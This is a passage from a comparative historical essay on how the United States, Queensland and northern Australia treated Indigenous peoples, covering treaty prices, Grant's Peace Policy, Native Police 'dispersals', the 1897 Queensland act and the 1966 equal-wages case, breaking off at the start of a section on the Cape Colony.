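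In *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis, Wood (1992) tested this idea on treaties between the tribes and the United States and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. The finding fits the better price the Ohio tribes got at Greenville after destroying an American army.

The government's growing strength may not have been the only reason prices fell. In the same years, disease and the loss of game made tribes weaker and hungrier, which would have lowered prices even without more soldiers. Canada had very few soldiers on the plains in 1871 but paid in much the same way as the United States. The *Encyclopedia of the Great Plains* puts the average price across the central and northern plains at ten cents an acre. Treaty prices are also imperfect evidence, since the Senate cut some payments after the tribes had signed, and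 officials stole others.

### When fighting became cheap

Kades uses an analogy to explain how the loss of game affected bargaining over land. A factory owner would pay up to $200,000 for a neighbor's farm, and the farmer would take no less than $100,000. Then smoke from the factory spoils the crops, and the farmer becomes willing to sell for $50,000. The farmer might still hold out for more, but the range of possible prices has widened entirely in the buyer's favor. Unlike the farmer, who could sue over the smoke, the tribes had no such remedy when settlers and hunters destroyed their game. The loss left them with less reason to fight for the land and less food to sustain them if they did.

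The Peace Commission had expected this. "A few years of peace and the game will have disappeared," it wrote, and it thought the government could then gradually stop issuing food and clothing. From the early 1870s commercial hunters killed millions of bison for their hides. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote in 1873 that he would not seriously regret the disappearance of the bison, because it would make Indians depend on farming sooner. The next year Congress passed a bill to protect the herds, but President Grant blocked it by leaving it unsigned. By 1883, according to the Montana Historical Society's *Newcomers Explore the Region*, fewer than 200 bison were left on the plains.

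Historians disagree about how far the government planned the slaughter of the buffalo. David Smits argues that the army encouraged it to defeat the tribes, and Sherman did suggest in 1868 inviting sportsmen to wipe out the herds between the railroads. William Dobak replies that hunters were after money and needed no encouragement. There is little evidence of a systematic military plan, but officials knew what the hunters were doing to the tribes, welcomed it and refused to stop it.

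The railroads that shipped the hides could also bring in soldiers. In his last report as head of the army, in 1883, Sherman credited railroads more than his own troops with ending Indian resistance. The Northern Pacific reached across Montana that year.

The war that Smith estimated would cost $50 million came sooner and cost far less than he expected. In December 1875, shortly after he published that estimate, his office gave the Sioux the ultimatum that led to war. The War Department later put the cost of the fighting at about $2.3 million, which would have paid for roughly a year and a half of Sioux rations. This figure probably understates the true cost by leaving out the pay of many soldiers whom the government would have employed anyway. For the same reason, a new war looks less expensive to a government that already has an army.

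In the accounts of 1868 to 1875, rations saved money only by preventing war. Once the tribes could not fight, rations saved almost nothing, and governments began to spend less on food. Congress had already made Walker's joke about the potatoes into law in March 1875, when it required able-bodied men on reservations to work for their supplies. In Canada, where the bison herds had collapsed by about 1879, officials withheld food from Cree bands until they settled on reserves. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald assured Parliament in 1882 that agents were keeping costs down "by refusing food until the Indians are on the verge of starvation."

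On the Blackfeet reservation in Montana, the bison disappeared before the government had arranged enough food to replace them. Between 400 and 600 people starved in the winter of 1883–84, perhaps a quarter of those living there. Thirteen years earlier, the government had sent cavalry to the Marias River in response to the threat of a war with the Blackfeet, but it was slow to send food when they were starving and posed no threat.

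Cost therefore explains why the government fed dangerous tribes, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Congress kept feeding harmless ones. Congress did economize on their rations. In 1889, soon after the Sioux had given up more of their reservation, officials cut the yearly beef issue by two million pounds at the Rosebud agency and by one million at Pine Ridge. General Nelson Miles reported the next year that the Sioux had often been living on half or two-thirds rations. Many had turned to the Ghost Dance, a religious movement that promised the return of the bison and the dead. Alarmed, the government sent thousands of soldiers, many by rail. On December 29, 1890, at Wounded Knee Creek, the cavalry killed at least 150 Lakota, and probably many more, mostly in a single morning. By comparison, a whole year's campaign on the same plains in 1865 had killed 15 or 20 Indians, by the Peace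 Commission's count.

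## Grant's Peace Policy and the churches, 1869–1882

President Ulysses Grant, who took office in March 1869, let religious reformers who had long protested the treatment of Indians run much of the Indian service. Churches nominated the agents who governed the reservations. People called this the Quaker Policy at first and later the Peace Policy.

Grant explained the policy to Congress in December 1869. Railroads were bringing settlers into contact with every tribe, he wrote, and one side or the other would have to give way. He called a system that looked to "the extinction of a race" too horrible to adopt, because it would bring down "the wrath of all Christendom" and teach citizens to disregard human life. The only alternative he saw was to put all Indians on large reservations and protect them there. He referred Congress to the report of his new Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Ely Parker,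 for the details.

### The reformers and the Board

The Quakers were the best known of the reformers. They refused on principle to take part in war, and they had a reputation for honest dealing with Indians dating from William Penn's colony. Since the Minnesota war of 1862, Bishop Henry Whipple had been asking for an independent commission to take Indian affairs away from party politicians. Wealthy Protestant laymen, such as the Philadelphia merchant William Welsh, supplied money and connections.

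The reformers wanted Indians to survive as Christian farmers who had given up their own customs. They therefore accepted reservations, which would hold people in one place while missionaries taught them.

In April 1869 Congress let Grant appoint a Board of Indian Commissioners of up to ten unpaid men "eminent for their intelligence and philanthropy." He appointed only white Protestants. The Board and the Secretary of the Interior jointly controlled a new $2 million fund for keeping the peace and bringing tribes onto reservations.

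Parker, a Seneca from New York who had been Grant's military secretary during the Civil War, was the first Indian to run the Indian Office. Welsh, the Board's first chairman, soon resigned because he thought it had too little power, and then accused Parker of mismanaging contracts. A congressional investigation cleared Parker of fraud, but Congress gave the Board authority to review his office's payments. Parker resigned in 1871, complaining that the new rule made him the Board's clerk. A year later the Interior Department thanked Welsh for his *Report of a Visit to the Sioux and Ponka Indians*, which covered agencies the government had assigned to the Episcopal Church, to which Welsh belonged.

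The Board soon lost its influence. Its original members resigned in 1874 because the Interior Department kept ignoring their findings about fraud.

### How the churches got the agencies

Grant at first gave Quakers the agencies in Nebraska, Kansas and the western part of Indian Territory, and assigned army officers to nearly all the others. In July 1870, after the Marias River massacre, Congress barred officers from civil posts. In the *Annual report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs* for 1870, Parker regretted losing the officers, who he said had done the work faithfully and efficiently.

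Members of Congress supported the ban partly out of outrage over the massacre and partly because they expected to regain control of agents' jobs, which they had been used to handing out as political favors. Grant instead invited other denominations to nominate agents, as the Quakers had done. Francis Walker, who succeeded Parker as Commissioner of Indian Affairs, wrote in 1872 that the official reason for involving the churches was to prevent quarrels between agents and missionaries, but he acknowledged that Grant also wanted to take the appointments "out of the domain of politics."

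By 1872 the government had divided 73 agencies among the churches. The two branches of the Quakers had 16, the Methodists 14, the Presbyterians nine, the Episcopalians eight and the Catholics seven. The Baptists and the Dutch Reformed Church had five each, and five smaller groups shared the other nine.

Catholics had expected about 38 agencies, because their priests had been the first missionaries at that number. They had good reason to complain. In 1870 Parker had reported that, according to people who knew Arizona, the Apache would listen only to Catholic clergy, and he suggested that the government encourage priests to work there. But the government gave the Arizona agencies to the Dutch Reformed Church. It assigned agencies without asking the Indians which church they preferred. In 1874 Catholics set up their own bureau in Washington to defend their missions.

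### The end of treaty-making

Parker wanted the government to stop making treaties with tribes. He argued in 1869 that a treaty required two sovereign powers, each able to make its own people obey, and that no tribe had a government that strong. Treaties had given Indians a false idea of their independence, he wrote, and the government should end the "cruel farce," though it still had to honor the treaties it had already made. Yet as a young man he had helped the Tonawanda Seneca keep part of their reservation through a treaty.

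Congress ended treaty-making mainly because the House and Senate quarreled over money. When payments under the Peace Commission's treaties of 1867 and 1868 came due, the House refused to fund obligations it had never agreed to. The $2 million fund of 1869 was a compromise that let the government feed the tribes without the House endorsing the treaties. House members were also angry about an 1868 treaty that would have sold eight million acres of Osage land in Kansas to a railroad company for about 20 cents an acre. The sale would have kept the land from settlers and given the House no say. Grant withdrew the treaty, and in 1870 Congress arranged the land's sale by ordinary law.

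On March 3, 1871, in a clause of a spending bill, Congress declared that it would no longer recognize any tribe as an independent power with which the United States could make treaties. Walker blamed the change on "the insolence of conscious strength" and the jealousy of the House. He complained that Congress had put nothing in place of treaties. Agents had no powers as magistrates, and no law punished an Indian for a crime against another Indian. The Indian Office did its work, he wrote, by "sufferance, not law." Existing treaties remained valid, but the House and Senate could now settle a tribe's future by statute, so the tribes lost their best legal means of bargaining just as the reformers had gained control of the agencies.

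### Inside and outside the line

The Peace Policy applied only on the reservations. In June 1869 Parker told his agents that the government would secure Indians' legal rights, settle them on reservations and help them farm. The army would control any who refused to move there and would treat them as friendly or hostile "as circumstances might justify." The War Department issued matching orders, and Parker was pleased that the two departments now understood each other perfectly.

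Walker called attacks on bands outside the boundaries "discipline," not war, and thought that seeing them frightened those who had stayed inside. He described General Crook's campaign against the Apache as fully consistent with the Peace Policy.

Church agents could be as eager as officers to bring people onto reservations. In 1872 John Monteith, the agent the Presbyterians had nominated for the Nez Perce of Idaho, was proud of his boarding school, which had 20 boys and three girls, and of the federal money he had for two churches and a hospital. But about half the tribe rejected the treaty that had created the reservation, saying that a chief named Lawyer had sold their country and kept his own. They lived along the Snake River and asked the agency for almost nothing. Monteith recommended moving them onto the reservation because settlers were getting impatient. The army's attempt to do so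 in 1877 started a war, and the government sent the captured survivors to Indian Territory.

### Lawrie Tatum at Fort Sill

Lawrie Tatum, a Quaker farmer from Iowa, took charge of the Kiowa and Comanche agency near Fort Sill in Indian Territory, not far from the Texas border, in July 1869. Both tribes had long raided Texas for horses, mules and captives, and they saw no reason to stop.

The government gave the Kiowas and Comanches little reason to stay on the reservation. Franklin (2010), in *Sherman's Lieutenants*, describes how badly it supplied them. Kiowas told Tatum that the United States had penned them up on a small tract and then issued half their rations in corn, which whites fed to their horses and mules. The Comanches had about 16,000 horses, too many for the grass near the fort, so they camped some 35 miles away. The agency issued rations every two weeks, and collecting them could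 take four days. In April 1870 Colonel Benjamin Grierson, the commander at Fort Sill, wrote that the Indians were getting only the poorest beef. Some chiefs said they must leave or starve. If they left, Grierson expected to have to force them back, which he called "gross injustice."

Tatum was away three times in his first two years, once for about three months, and Franklin thinks Grierson probably did most of the peacemaking. The raids continued. Some Kiowas and Comanches told Tatum that they got more from the government by raiding than by behaving well. By October 1870 Parker was recommending that the army take control of both tribes, although in the same report he praised the prudence of their Quaker agents.

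In May 1871 Kiowa raiders attacked a wagon train in northern Texas and killed seven men. Shortly before, they had let another party pass without knowing that General Sherman was in it. When the Kiowa leader Satanta came to the agency for rations, he told Tatum that he had led the attack. Tatum asked Sherman, who had just reached Fort Sill, to arrest Satanta and the other leaders. According to Kilbourne's *The Arrest of the Kiowa Chiefs*, Sherman told the chiefs that he would send the killers to Texas for trial. One of them, Satank, attacked a guard on the way, and soldiers shot him dead. A Texas court sentenced Satanta and Big Tree to hang, but the governor changed their sentences to life in prison, as Tatum had urged.

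Tatum's decision split the Quakers. Quakers in Ohio protested that November, but the national committee that oversaw the agents did not discipline him. After the raid, the government changed its rules so that soldiers could enter a reservation to arrest suspects. *If a War It May Be Called* (2014), a study of the episode, argues that religious language helped Americans go on calling the policy peaceful when it involved arrests, hostages and threats.

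Tatum moved further from his principles over the next two years. He withheld food from bands until they gave up white captives. In September 1872 Colonel Ranald Mackenzie attacked a Comanche village and took about 130 prisoners, mostly women and children. The army held them in Texas, and Comanches returned captives and stolen stock to get the prisoners back.

The Indian Office, however, wanted Satanta and Big Tree released. According to a letter in *Indian Papers of Texas and the Southwest, Vol. IV*, freeing them would "prevent, rather than encourage" raids. Tatum thought it would encourage them, and resigned in March 1873. At a council that October, Governor Edmund Davis of Texas agreed to release the two men if the Kiowas and Comanches stayed at the agency and reported for daily inspection.

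Texans and the army had meanwhile turned against the policy. Far Outliers' *Gen. Sherman vs. the Comanches* (2015) quotes the historian Pekka Hämäläinen, who says federal officials were embarrassed that Comanches were still selling people a few years after the Civil War had ended slavery. He adds that senior officers had opposed the policy from the start, partly for personal reasons, since the army was shrinking.

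In 1874 Comanches, Kiowas and Cheyennes attacked the commercial hunters who were killing off the southern bison, and the government let the army act as it saw fit on and off the reservations. American Heritage's *Prelude To War* (2025) quotes General Sheridan as calling the army's campaign the most successful of any Indian war. Soldiers killed few people but destroyed horses, lodges and winter food until the tribes surrendered. The government sent more than 70 prisoners to a fort in Florida without trial.

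The government never properly tried the peaceful half of its policy at Fort Sill, where the Quakers had taken on the hardest agency in the country. It required people to stay on the reservation but did not reliably feed them. Better rations alone would probably not have ended the raids, though, because raiding brought young men wealth and standing.

### The Modoc War

Although the Modoc of the Oregon–California border numbered only a few hundred, they did more damage to public support for the policy. After an 1864 treaty, the government moved them onto a reservation with the Klamath, on Klamath land, where they were unwelcome. A band under Kintpuash, whom settlers called Captain Jack, went home. In November 1872 soldiers tried to force the band back. The Modoc retreated into lava beds that formed a natural fortress, where 50 or 60 fighters held off an army that grew to several hundred men.

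Grant sent commissioners to negotiate with the Modoc. On April 11, 1873, during a meeting under truce, Kintpuash shot and killed General Edward Canby. Others killed Eleazar Thomas, a Methodist minister, and badly wounded the chief negotiator, Alfred Meacham. Sherman told the army that the "utter extermination" of the Modoc would be justified.

Grant wanted to punish only those responsible for the murders. After the Modoc band surrendered, the officer in command prepared to hang its leaders at once, but Washington ordered a military trial. The army hanged Kintpuash and three others in October. It shipped about 150 people to Indian Territory, including Modoc who had taken no part in the killings.

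Conscience and fear of disgrace best explain why the government spared the surviving Modoc prisoners. Cost cannot explain it, since the prisoners were helpless and the expensive part of the war was over. They also had no armed strength left to bargain with and no employers to protect them. The government still exiled the whole band, and few reformers objected. Meacham recovered and spent years lecturing in the Modocs' defense.

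### Soldiers or civilians

Each of these wars revived the demand to return Indian affairs to the War Department. Officers complained that one department fed the tribes while another had to fight them. They also argued that the army was more honest than civilian agents and already had men and supply lines in the West. The House voted for the transfer more than once, including in 1876, but the Senate would not agree.

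Opponents of moving the Indian Office to the War Department replied that men trained to fight could not be guardians. Nathaniel Taylor had made this case in 1868, asking whether peace was to mean massacre as at Sand Creek. He also warned that a large army in peacetime endangered the liberties of white citizens, an argument that appealed to people who cared little about Indians. A joint committee of Congress divided evenly on the question in 1879, and the Indian Office stayed in the Interior Department, which was probably the reformers' most lasting victory.

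### The churches lose their agencies

Church control ended gradually. Many denominations had trouble finding capable men who would live at a remote agency for a small salary, and some of the men they chose were incompetent or dishonest. The churches also fought over territory. The government had assigned Pine Ridge, the agency of Red Cloud's people, to the Episcopalians, although Red Cloud had asked for Catholic priests. When a priest arrived in 1879, the agent made him leave.

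After Grant left office in 1877, the Interior Department gradually took back the choice of agents, and some churches were glad to give up the role. In 1879 the Ohio Quakers who had protested against Tatum's use of soldiers rejoiced that their people had left government work. In the same statement they praised Captain Richard Pratt, who had run the prison in Florida, and supported his new boarding school for Indian children at Carlisle, Pennsylvania. In 1881 the government opened reservations to missionaries of any denomination, and in 1882 it stopped asking the churches to nominate agents.

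### Did it save lives?

The historian Gregory Michno counted 101 fights with Indians in 1869, 58 in 1870 and 15 in 1875. Walker wrote in 1874 that reported robberies and murders on the frontier had fallen steadily for three years. The number of fights then rose to 32 in 1876 and 43 in 1877. In Montana, where much of the Sioux war took place, casualties rose from 5 in 1875 to 613 in 1876.

These figures are weaker evidence for the policy than they seem. Walker had helped run it. The largest drop, from 1869 to 1870, came when army officers still held most of the agencies, so the churches deserve little credit for it. The starting year, 1869, was also violent because the army was still campaigning on the southern plains. The low count for 1875 followed the defeat of the Apache and the southern plains tribes, so it partly reflects the army's success.

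Diplomacy did prevent some fighting. In the spring of 1870 miners in Wyoming organized an expedition into country that the Sioux claimed, and Parker reported that the government had forbidden it. Red Cloud visited Washington at his own request, and Parker thought he went home firmly committed to peace. The government had, unusually, restrained whites before a war began, but when miners went into the Black Hills five years later, Grant let them stay.

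Historians disagree about Grant's sincerity. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians* accuses him of promising peace while secretly provoking the Sioux war. History News Network's *Ulysses Grant's Failed Attempt to Grant Native Americans Citizenship* is more sympathetic and emphasizes his belief that anyone could become an American. The two views are compatible, since a president could want Indians to become citizens and still take their land when they would not sell. Robert Keller, who studied the churches' part in the policy, concluded that it brought cultural destruction to most Indians.

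Francis Paul Prucha, whom Franklin quotes, called the policy "a state of mind" and noted that its principles were older than 1869 and outlived Grant's presidency. This is the strongest reason to think that moral concern mostly affected the form of the policy. Before the churches arrived, the government already had reservations, issued rations and used force against people who left. Macmillan's *Indian Wars and the Collapse of Comanchería*, a textbook account, stresses Grant's reluctance to spend more money and lose more lives, and notes that the policy pleased both friends of the Indians and people who wanted their land.

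Moral concern helped rule out extermination, as Grant said and as the Modoc case suggests. It also led to schools, better agents and a hearing in Washington for some Indigenous people. But the reformers rarely opposed confinement, because they needed it for their own plans, and many accepted further losses of Indigenous land for the same reason. Bishop Whipple, who had done as much as anyone to bring the policy about, served on the commission that pressed the Sioux to give up the Black Hills.

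## Queensland and northern Australia: from armed police to cattle-station labor

While President Grant was giving churches a say over American reservations, Queensland's government was sending mounted police to kill Aboriginal people who resisted settlers. Queensland had separated from New South Wales in 1859 and got its own parliament. It was more than twice the size of Texas and had a population of 28,000 at its first census, according to Buhrich, Richards and colleagues (2023).

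Britain still appointed Queensland's governor and could rebuke the colony. In late 1861 Aboriginal people killed 19 colonists at Cullin-la-Ringo, a station (ranch) in central Queensland, and police and settlers killed hundreds of people in return. Britain's colonial minister wrote that a civilized government ought to teach the difference between "discriminating justice and indiscriminate vengeance." Richards, in *Queensland Frontier Wars*, found no record of a reply. In 1874 London asked about new reports of slaughter. Queensland's police commissioner, David Seymour, replied that he had never heard of any in nearly fourteen years. A local commission on Aboriginal welfare declined to investigate the police because it thought frontier settlement could not survive without them.

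The British government was unlikely to hear a different view from its own staff. Evans (2023), in *Samuel Griffith and Queensland’s ‘War of Extermination’*, describes the career of Robert Herbert, who ran Queensland's government until 1866 and helped set up its police force. Herbert also belonged to a syndicate that used police violence to take Aboriginal land. From 1871 he was the senior permanent official at the Colonial Office, where he stayed for 21 years. In 1880 he wrote that "nothing more could be done" for "this interesting but hopeless race."

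### "Dispersal"

New South Wales formed the Native Police in 1848, and Queensland later took over the northern part of the force. In each detachment, six or eight Aboriginal troopers rode under one white officer. The government often recruited troopers by force and used them far from home, against people they regarded as strangers or enemies. National Indigenous Times' *The brutal history of Queensland's Native Mounted Police* describes the force's usual method as a surprise attack on a camp at dawn. Many troopers deserted, and officers killed some of the deserters.

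The Native Police rules of 1866 told officers to "disperse" any large gathering of Aboriginal people without "unnecessary violence." As Loos points out in *Invasion and Resistance*, nobody could do that without some violence, and "dispersal" became the usual word for shooting people. The law officers of New South Wales had earlier advised that the police should inquire into every death and report exactly what the dead had done to resist, according to a selection of documents from Queensland State Archives. An officer who wrote only that he had dispersed a mob did not tell the government how many people he had killed or why. Very few patrol reports survive, according to the Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Mapping and Tracking the Native Police in Moreton Bay*.

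Officers usually faced nothing worse than dismissal. In 1876 the attorney general, Samuel Griffith, ordered the prosecution of Frederick Wheeler, an officer who had flogged a young station worker named Jemmy to death. White witnesses were ready to testify, but a Supreme Court judge granted Wheeler bail and he fled the colony. In 1880 opposition members asked for a royal commission on the force, but the assembly rejected it by 24 votes to 17. Evans notes that half of those who voted against it were pastoralists, who grazed sheep and cattle on Aboriginal land.

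Saving money helped lead to peace on the American plains, but not in Queensland in the same years. In 1870 Arthur Palmer, the minister responsible for the police, did not want to pay for more police stations, so he encouraged settlers to defend themselves "with arms in their hands." Aboriginal people lived in small groups without guns, so settlers could attack them without an expensive army.

### Forty-one thousand deaths?

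Loos listed 470 settlers and employees whom Aboriginal people reportedly killed in North Queensland between 1861 and 1897, including 102 Chinese and 43 Aboriginal workers. He guessed that at least ten Aboriginal people died for each person on the list, a total of 4,000 or more, and thought this was probably much too low.

Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, based their estimate on Native Police patrols instead. A critical account, The Wild Geese's *Estimating Frontier War Casualties*, sets out their steps. They identified about 84 Native Police camps, which operated for a combined 596 years. At ten patrols per camp each year, there would have been about 6,000 patrols. They concluded from the surviving records that 57 percent of patrols, or 3,420, ended in a dispersal. Their total of 41,040 deaths, quoted in a news article archived by News Sniffer,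 works out at 12 per dispersal. They then added killings by settlers and killings before 1859 to reach a minimum of 65,180 deaths for Queensland.

Because the method multiplies several estimates, modest changes to them have large effects on the result. If six people died in an average dispersal, the police total would be about 20,500. If, in addition, only 30 percent of patrols ended in killing, the total would be 10,800. For comparison, the Newcastle researchers' list of massacres documents about 10,700 deaths across Australia, though it leaves out smaller killings and those that left no evidence.

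Finnane and Richards (2024), in *Speculating about genocide*, call the method unreliable. They find errors in the counting and arithmetic, and argue that Evans and Ørsted-Jensen underestimated how unrepresentative the surviving records are. A patrol that killed a dozen people was more likely to appear in a newspaper or government file than one that found an empty camp. But officers also had good reason to hide their worst killings, so the records could lead to an undercount too. Finnane and Richards recommend detailed studies of single districts. Jonathan Richards himself calls the violence genocide, so their criticism is not an attempt to play it down. The force certainly killed thousands of people and may have killed tens of thousands, but the records are too poor to support a figure as exact as 41,040.

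### Food for the rainforest

By the mid-1880s the police were failing to stop Aboriginal people from raiding farms near Cairns and disappearing into the rainforest. Seymour, who had defended the force for twenty years, concluded that the raiders were hungry. Settlers would go on losing food, he wrote, "no matter how strong the police may be." Griffith, by then premier, began replacing the Native Police with ordinary police. Over four years the number of Native Police detachments fell from 13 to 5, and 19 ordinary police stations opened. Some of these stations also gave out beef, flour, tea and sugar.

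Loos credits the change to Aboriginal resistance, which had made the old policy too slow and costly. The payments at Atherton, where the government's ration policy took shape, support this. The government cut them from £20 a month to £15 in the early 1890s, and to £10 by 1898. As on the American reservations, officials spent less on Indigenous people once they were less dangerous, although Queensland was also opening ration stations elsewhere by then.

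### Meston and the act of 1897

Archibald Meston, a journalist and former member of parliament, wrote in 1884 that it was sometimes necessary to shoot Aboriginal people. By 1890 he was calling the Native Police "licensed professional slaughterers." In 1895 Horace Tozer, the minister in charge of Aboriginal affairs, asked him for a plan, and Meston proposed reserves where Aboriginal people would live apart from whites for several generations.

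Tozer sent Meston north the next year to see conditions there. Police told him that people often ran into three small townships at night to escape armed men who were trying to rape the women. Meston also reported kidnapped children, widespread venereal disease, and opium that was killing people or making them dependent on whoever supplied it. The new police commissioner, William Parry-Okeden, rejected much of what Meston said about the police but described the settlers as even worse.

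Meston later claimed to have devised the resulting law alone. Memmott and Richards (2021), in *'Where is the Aboriginal Act?'*, name Parry-Okeden, Tozer and the politician Arthur Rutledge as its co-authors and call Meston's expertise "mostly opportunistic propaganda."

The Aboriginals Protection and Restriction of the Sale of Opium Act of December 1897 let the minister send any Aboriginal person to a reserve or move them from one reserve to another. Local "protectors," most of them police officers, controlled who could employ Aboriginal people. The act also allowed regulations that let protectors jail someone for up to fourteen days. Tozer had told parliament that he did not mean to force anyone to stay on a reserve, but the act gave people no right of appeal.

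Members of both houses spoke of a duty to the people whose land they had taken, and Tozer hoped to show "the civilized world" that Queensland could do better. Many probably felt guilty, with some reason. But the assembly had heard much the same evidence in 1880 and refused even to inquire. By 1897 a kinder policy was much less risky. Loos lists 206 settlers and employees killed in the 1870s, 136 in the 1880s and 52 from 1890 on, with only one in each of the last two years. The end of armed resistance explains the timing of the act better than a change of heart does, but conscience and embarrassment are the most likely reasons the government did anything at all for people who no longer threatened it.

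Much of the debate and six of the act's 33 clauses dealt with opium. The drug was a real danger, but parliament could have banned its sale without taking power to move people who had never used it.

Employers had more influence over the details. In 1884 Griffith had introduced a bill to protect Aboriginal workers on fishing boats, and pastoralists in parliament cut its penalties to almost nothing because they feared similar rules for their stations. Nobody opposed the main aims of the 1897 act, and Tozer promised that it would not contain "a single word" about rates of pay. Workers could not leave a job before their agreement ended. Meston had wanted to ban Aboriginal labor on the pearling boats because he thought no regulation could protect the crews, but the government would not impose a full ban. Queensland State Archives describes the reserves as largely pools of labor for European employers.

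### Letting people in

Some pastoralists had been making their own peace since the 1860s. After about eight years of fighting, J. Hall Scott of Strathbogie station in North Queensland told the government that he and others had agreed on "terms of friendship" with local people and admitted them to their stations. Settlers called this "letting in." Under such terms, local people promised not to spear cattle or burn the grass. Charles Eden, who wrote about life in the colony, described the people let in as herding a few sheep, chopping wood and doing odd jobs. In return they got small presents, such as blankets, and protection while they behaved well.

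Loos finds that some settlers had wanted to end the fighting earlier, but their neighbors did not listen until the killing had reduced the Aboriginal population and the settlers were less afraid. The need for labor seldom stopped the conquest of a district, but once the settlers were winning, it gave them a reason to keep the survivors nearby.

Cattlemen reached the Victoria River district of the Northern Territory in 1882–83 and moved into the Kimberley, in the north of Western Australia, at about the same time. Few white workers wanted to live so far from a town, and those who did expected high wages. *Where were the Aborigines?* (Wootten 2016) quotes the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose, who writes that Aboriginal people at Victoria River either fought and died or "worked their lives out for the benefit of others." When the white staff of Elsey station fired their revolvers into the air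 in 1902 to celebrate Edward VII's coronation, every Aboriginal person there fled into the dark, probably thinking a massacre was starting. The industry's need for workers did not protect everyone on cattle country. As late as 1928, a constable's parties killed dozens of people on and around Coniston station.

J. W. Bleakley, Queensland's chief protector, inspected the Northern Territory for the federal government and reported in 1929 that the Territory's cattle industry depended completely on Aboriginal workers. He thought most of the smaller stations would have to close without them. The stations paid mainly in food, clothing and tobacco, and workers shared their rations with relatives in the camp.

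Station owners depended on Aboriginal workers but did not treat them generously. Two anthropologists, Ronald and Catherine Berndt, studied stations owned by Vesteys, a British meat company, in 1944–46 and found very few children. They summed up a common attitude in the camps as "Why should we breed more people" for Europeans to use. The company needed workers immediately, and new babies would be too young to work for many years. On these stations, the demand for labor kept people alive but did little to ensure another generation.

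The historian Ann McGrath gives a less bleak account in *Born in the Cattle* (1987), which draws on interviews with people who had lived and worked on the stations. She calls stock work "a far cry from plantation slavery" (quoted in Wood 1991, an opinion piece on the wages case). Aboriginal people on the stations could stay on their own country, hold ceremonies in the wet season, when there was little work, and take pride in their skill with horses and cattle. One Kimberley owner described an unwritten law that "it was our station but their land." Wootten thinks relations were often friendly on small family stations and conditions were worst on large ones with distant owners.

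### The equal-wages decision

In 1965 most of the Northern Territory's 2,500 Aboriginal cattle workers earned no more than £3 3s 3d a week, according to the National Museum of Australia's *North Australian Workers Union test case*. White drovers got five times as much. That January the union asked the Arbitration Commission, a national tribunal that set minimum wages, to put Aboriginal workers on the same scale as whites. It hoped for raises of $4 to $20 a week, as a newspaper in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand reported. (Australia replaced pounds with dollars during the case, at two dollars to the pound.)

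The owners said that only 20 to 25 percent of their Aboriginal stockmen did work worth the full wage. They warned that the camps would probably close if they had to pay it to everyone. They also said they could manage without the camps, because new fences needed fewer riders to patrol them, helicopters and motorcycles could round up cattle, and trucks could take the animals to market. Washing machines could replace the women who worked in the homesteads.

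The commission heard thirty days of evidence, but nobody called an Aboriginal witness. The union correctly thought the principle of equal pay was enough to win the case. On March 7, 1966, the commission ruled that there must be one industrial law for all Australians. It accepted that some people would lose their jobs and delayed the change until December 1968, partly to let owners consider hiring whites instead, according to the Australian Trade Union Institute's *The long campaign by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander workers* (2021).

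Aboriginal employment on the stations fell sharply over the next ten years. Wootten, who had been one of the owners' lawyers, describes an eviction in the Kimberley in January 1969. The people of Christmas Creek station were on a long holiday walk when staff from another station told them to get onto trailers. The staff left them, including old people, beside a rising river overnight without food. Their home station then told the authorities that it had discharged them for good and would call the police if they came back.

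Other people left by choice. About eighty walked off Newcastle Waters in April 1966 because they did not want to wait for equal pay. That August Vincent Lingiari led about eighty people, mostly Gurindji, off Wave Hill station. Anthony (2021) calls their nine-year strike the longest in Australian history. The strikers had complained of bad food and of white stockmen who took advantage of Aboriginal women, but they came to want their land most.

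### Wages or helicopters

The Aboriginal leader Noel Pearson named the decision as the first of three causes of his people's "descent into hell," along with welfare payments and the right to drink in pubs. Wood also blames equal pay for the unemployment that followed. The National Museum of Australia's *Equal wages, 1963–66* supports this view, noting that many owners had said they expected to switch to white workers and then did.

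Most of the machines were available before the ruling, and owners were already starting to use them. Owners told the commission that higher wages would make them modernize faster, so wages and machinery worked together to reduce jobs. Replacing ten stockmen with a helicopter made little financial sense while each man cost a fifth of a white man's wage, but it could save money once they earned the full amount. Jobs also disappeared in states that copied the ruling, but the same machines arrived there too, so this does not show which mattered more. Beef prices then collapsed in 1974. The ruling probably explains why so many people lost their jobs around 1970, but it is unlikely that most of those jobs would have lasted much longer without it.

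Under the old system, a station had also fed a whole camp in return for the labor of a few, but under the new rules it owed wages only to the people it hired. Shirley Andrews, a leading campaigner for equal pay, later thought it had been a mistake to ask for individual wages and that the owners should have paid each community as a group.

When owners stopped needing the camps, they evicted people but did not go back to killing them. By then Aboriginal people had other protections. The police no longer shot people to clear land for cattle, and the federal government had promised during the case to look after anyone who lost a living. It did so grudgingly, and Services Australia's *Government restricts access to equal wages and payments* describes how officials steered people toward a training allowance that paid less than unemployment benefit. Many families ended up on government settlements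 or in camps at the edge of towns such as Fitzroy Crossing, often far from their own country.

Some Aboriginal communities got land back. A federal committee appointed in 1970 recommended cutting small living areas out of the cattle leases, and communities eventually obtained more than a hundred of them, though none was big enough for a herd. The Yungngora people had walked off Noonkanbah cattle station in the Kimberley in 1971. Five years later a federal land fund bought the station's lease for them, and about 200 of them moved back.

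## South Africa: reserves as a source of cheap labor

Ranchers in northern Australia took in Aboriginal survivors once they needed stockmen, and Colin Tatz thought the need for workers had protected Africans in South Africa too. The Cape Colony is a good test of this. Its frontier farmers were always short of labor, yet in the eighteenth century they nearly wiped out the San, who were hunter-gatherers. Later governments taxed, ruled and hired the much larger farming peoples to the east.

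### Commandos and the San

The San lived in bands of about ten to thirty people. Probably 30,000 San were living in what became the Cape Colony when the Dutch East India Company settled there in 1652. From about 1700, Dutch-speaking stock farmers called trekboers moved into the dry interior, took over the springs and shot the game. San bands raided the farmers' herds and killed their herdsmen, and by the 1770s had stopped the colony's advance.

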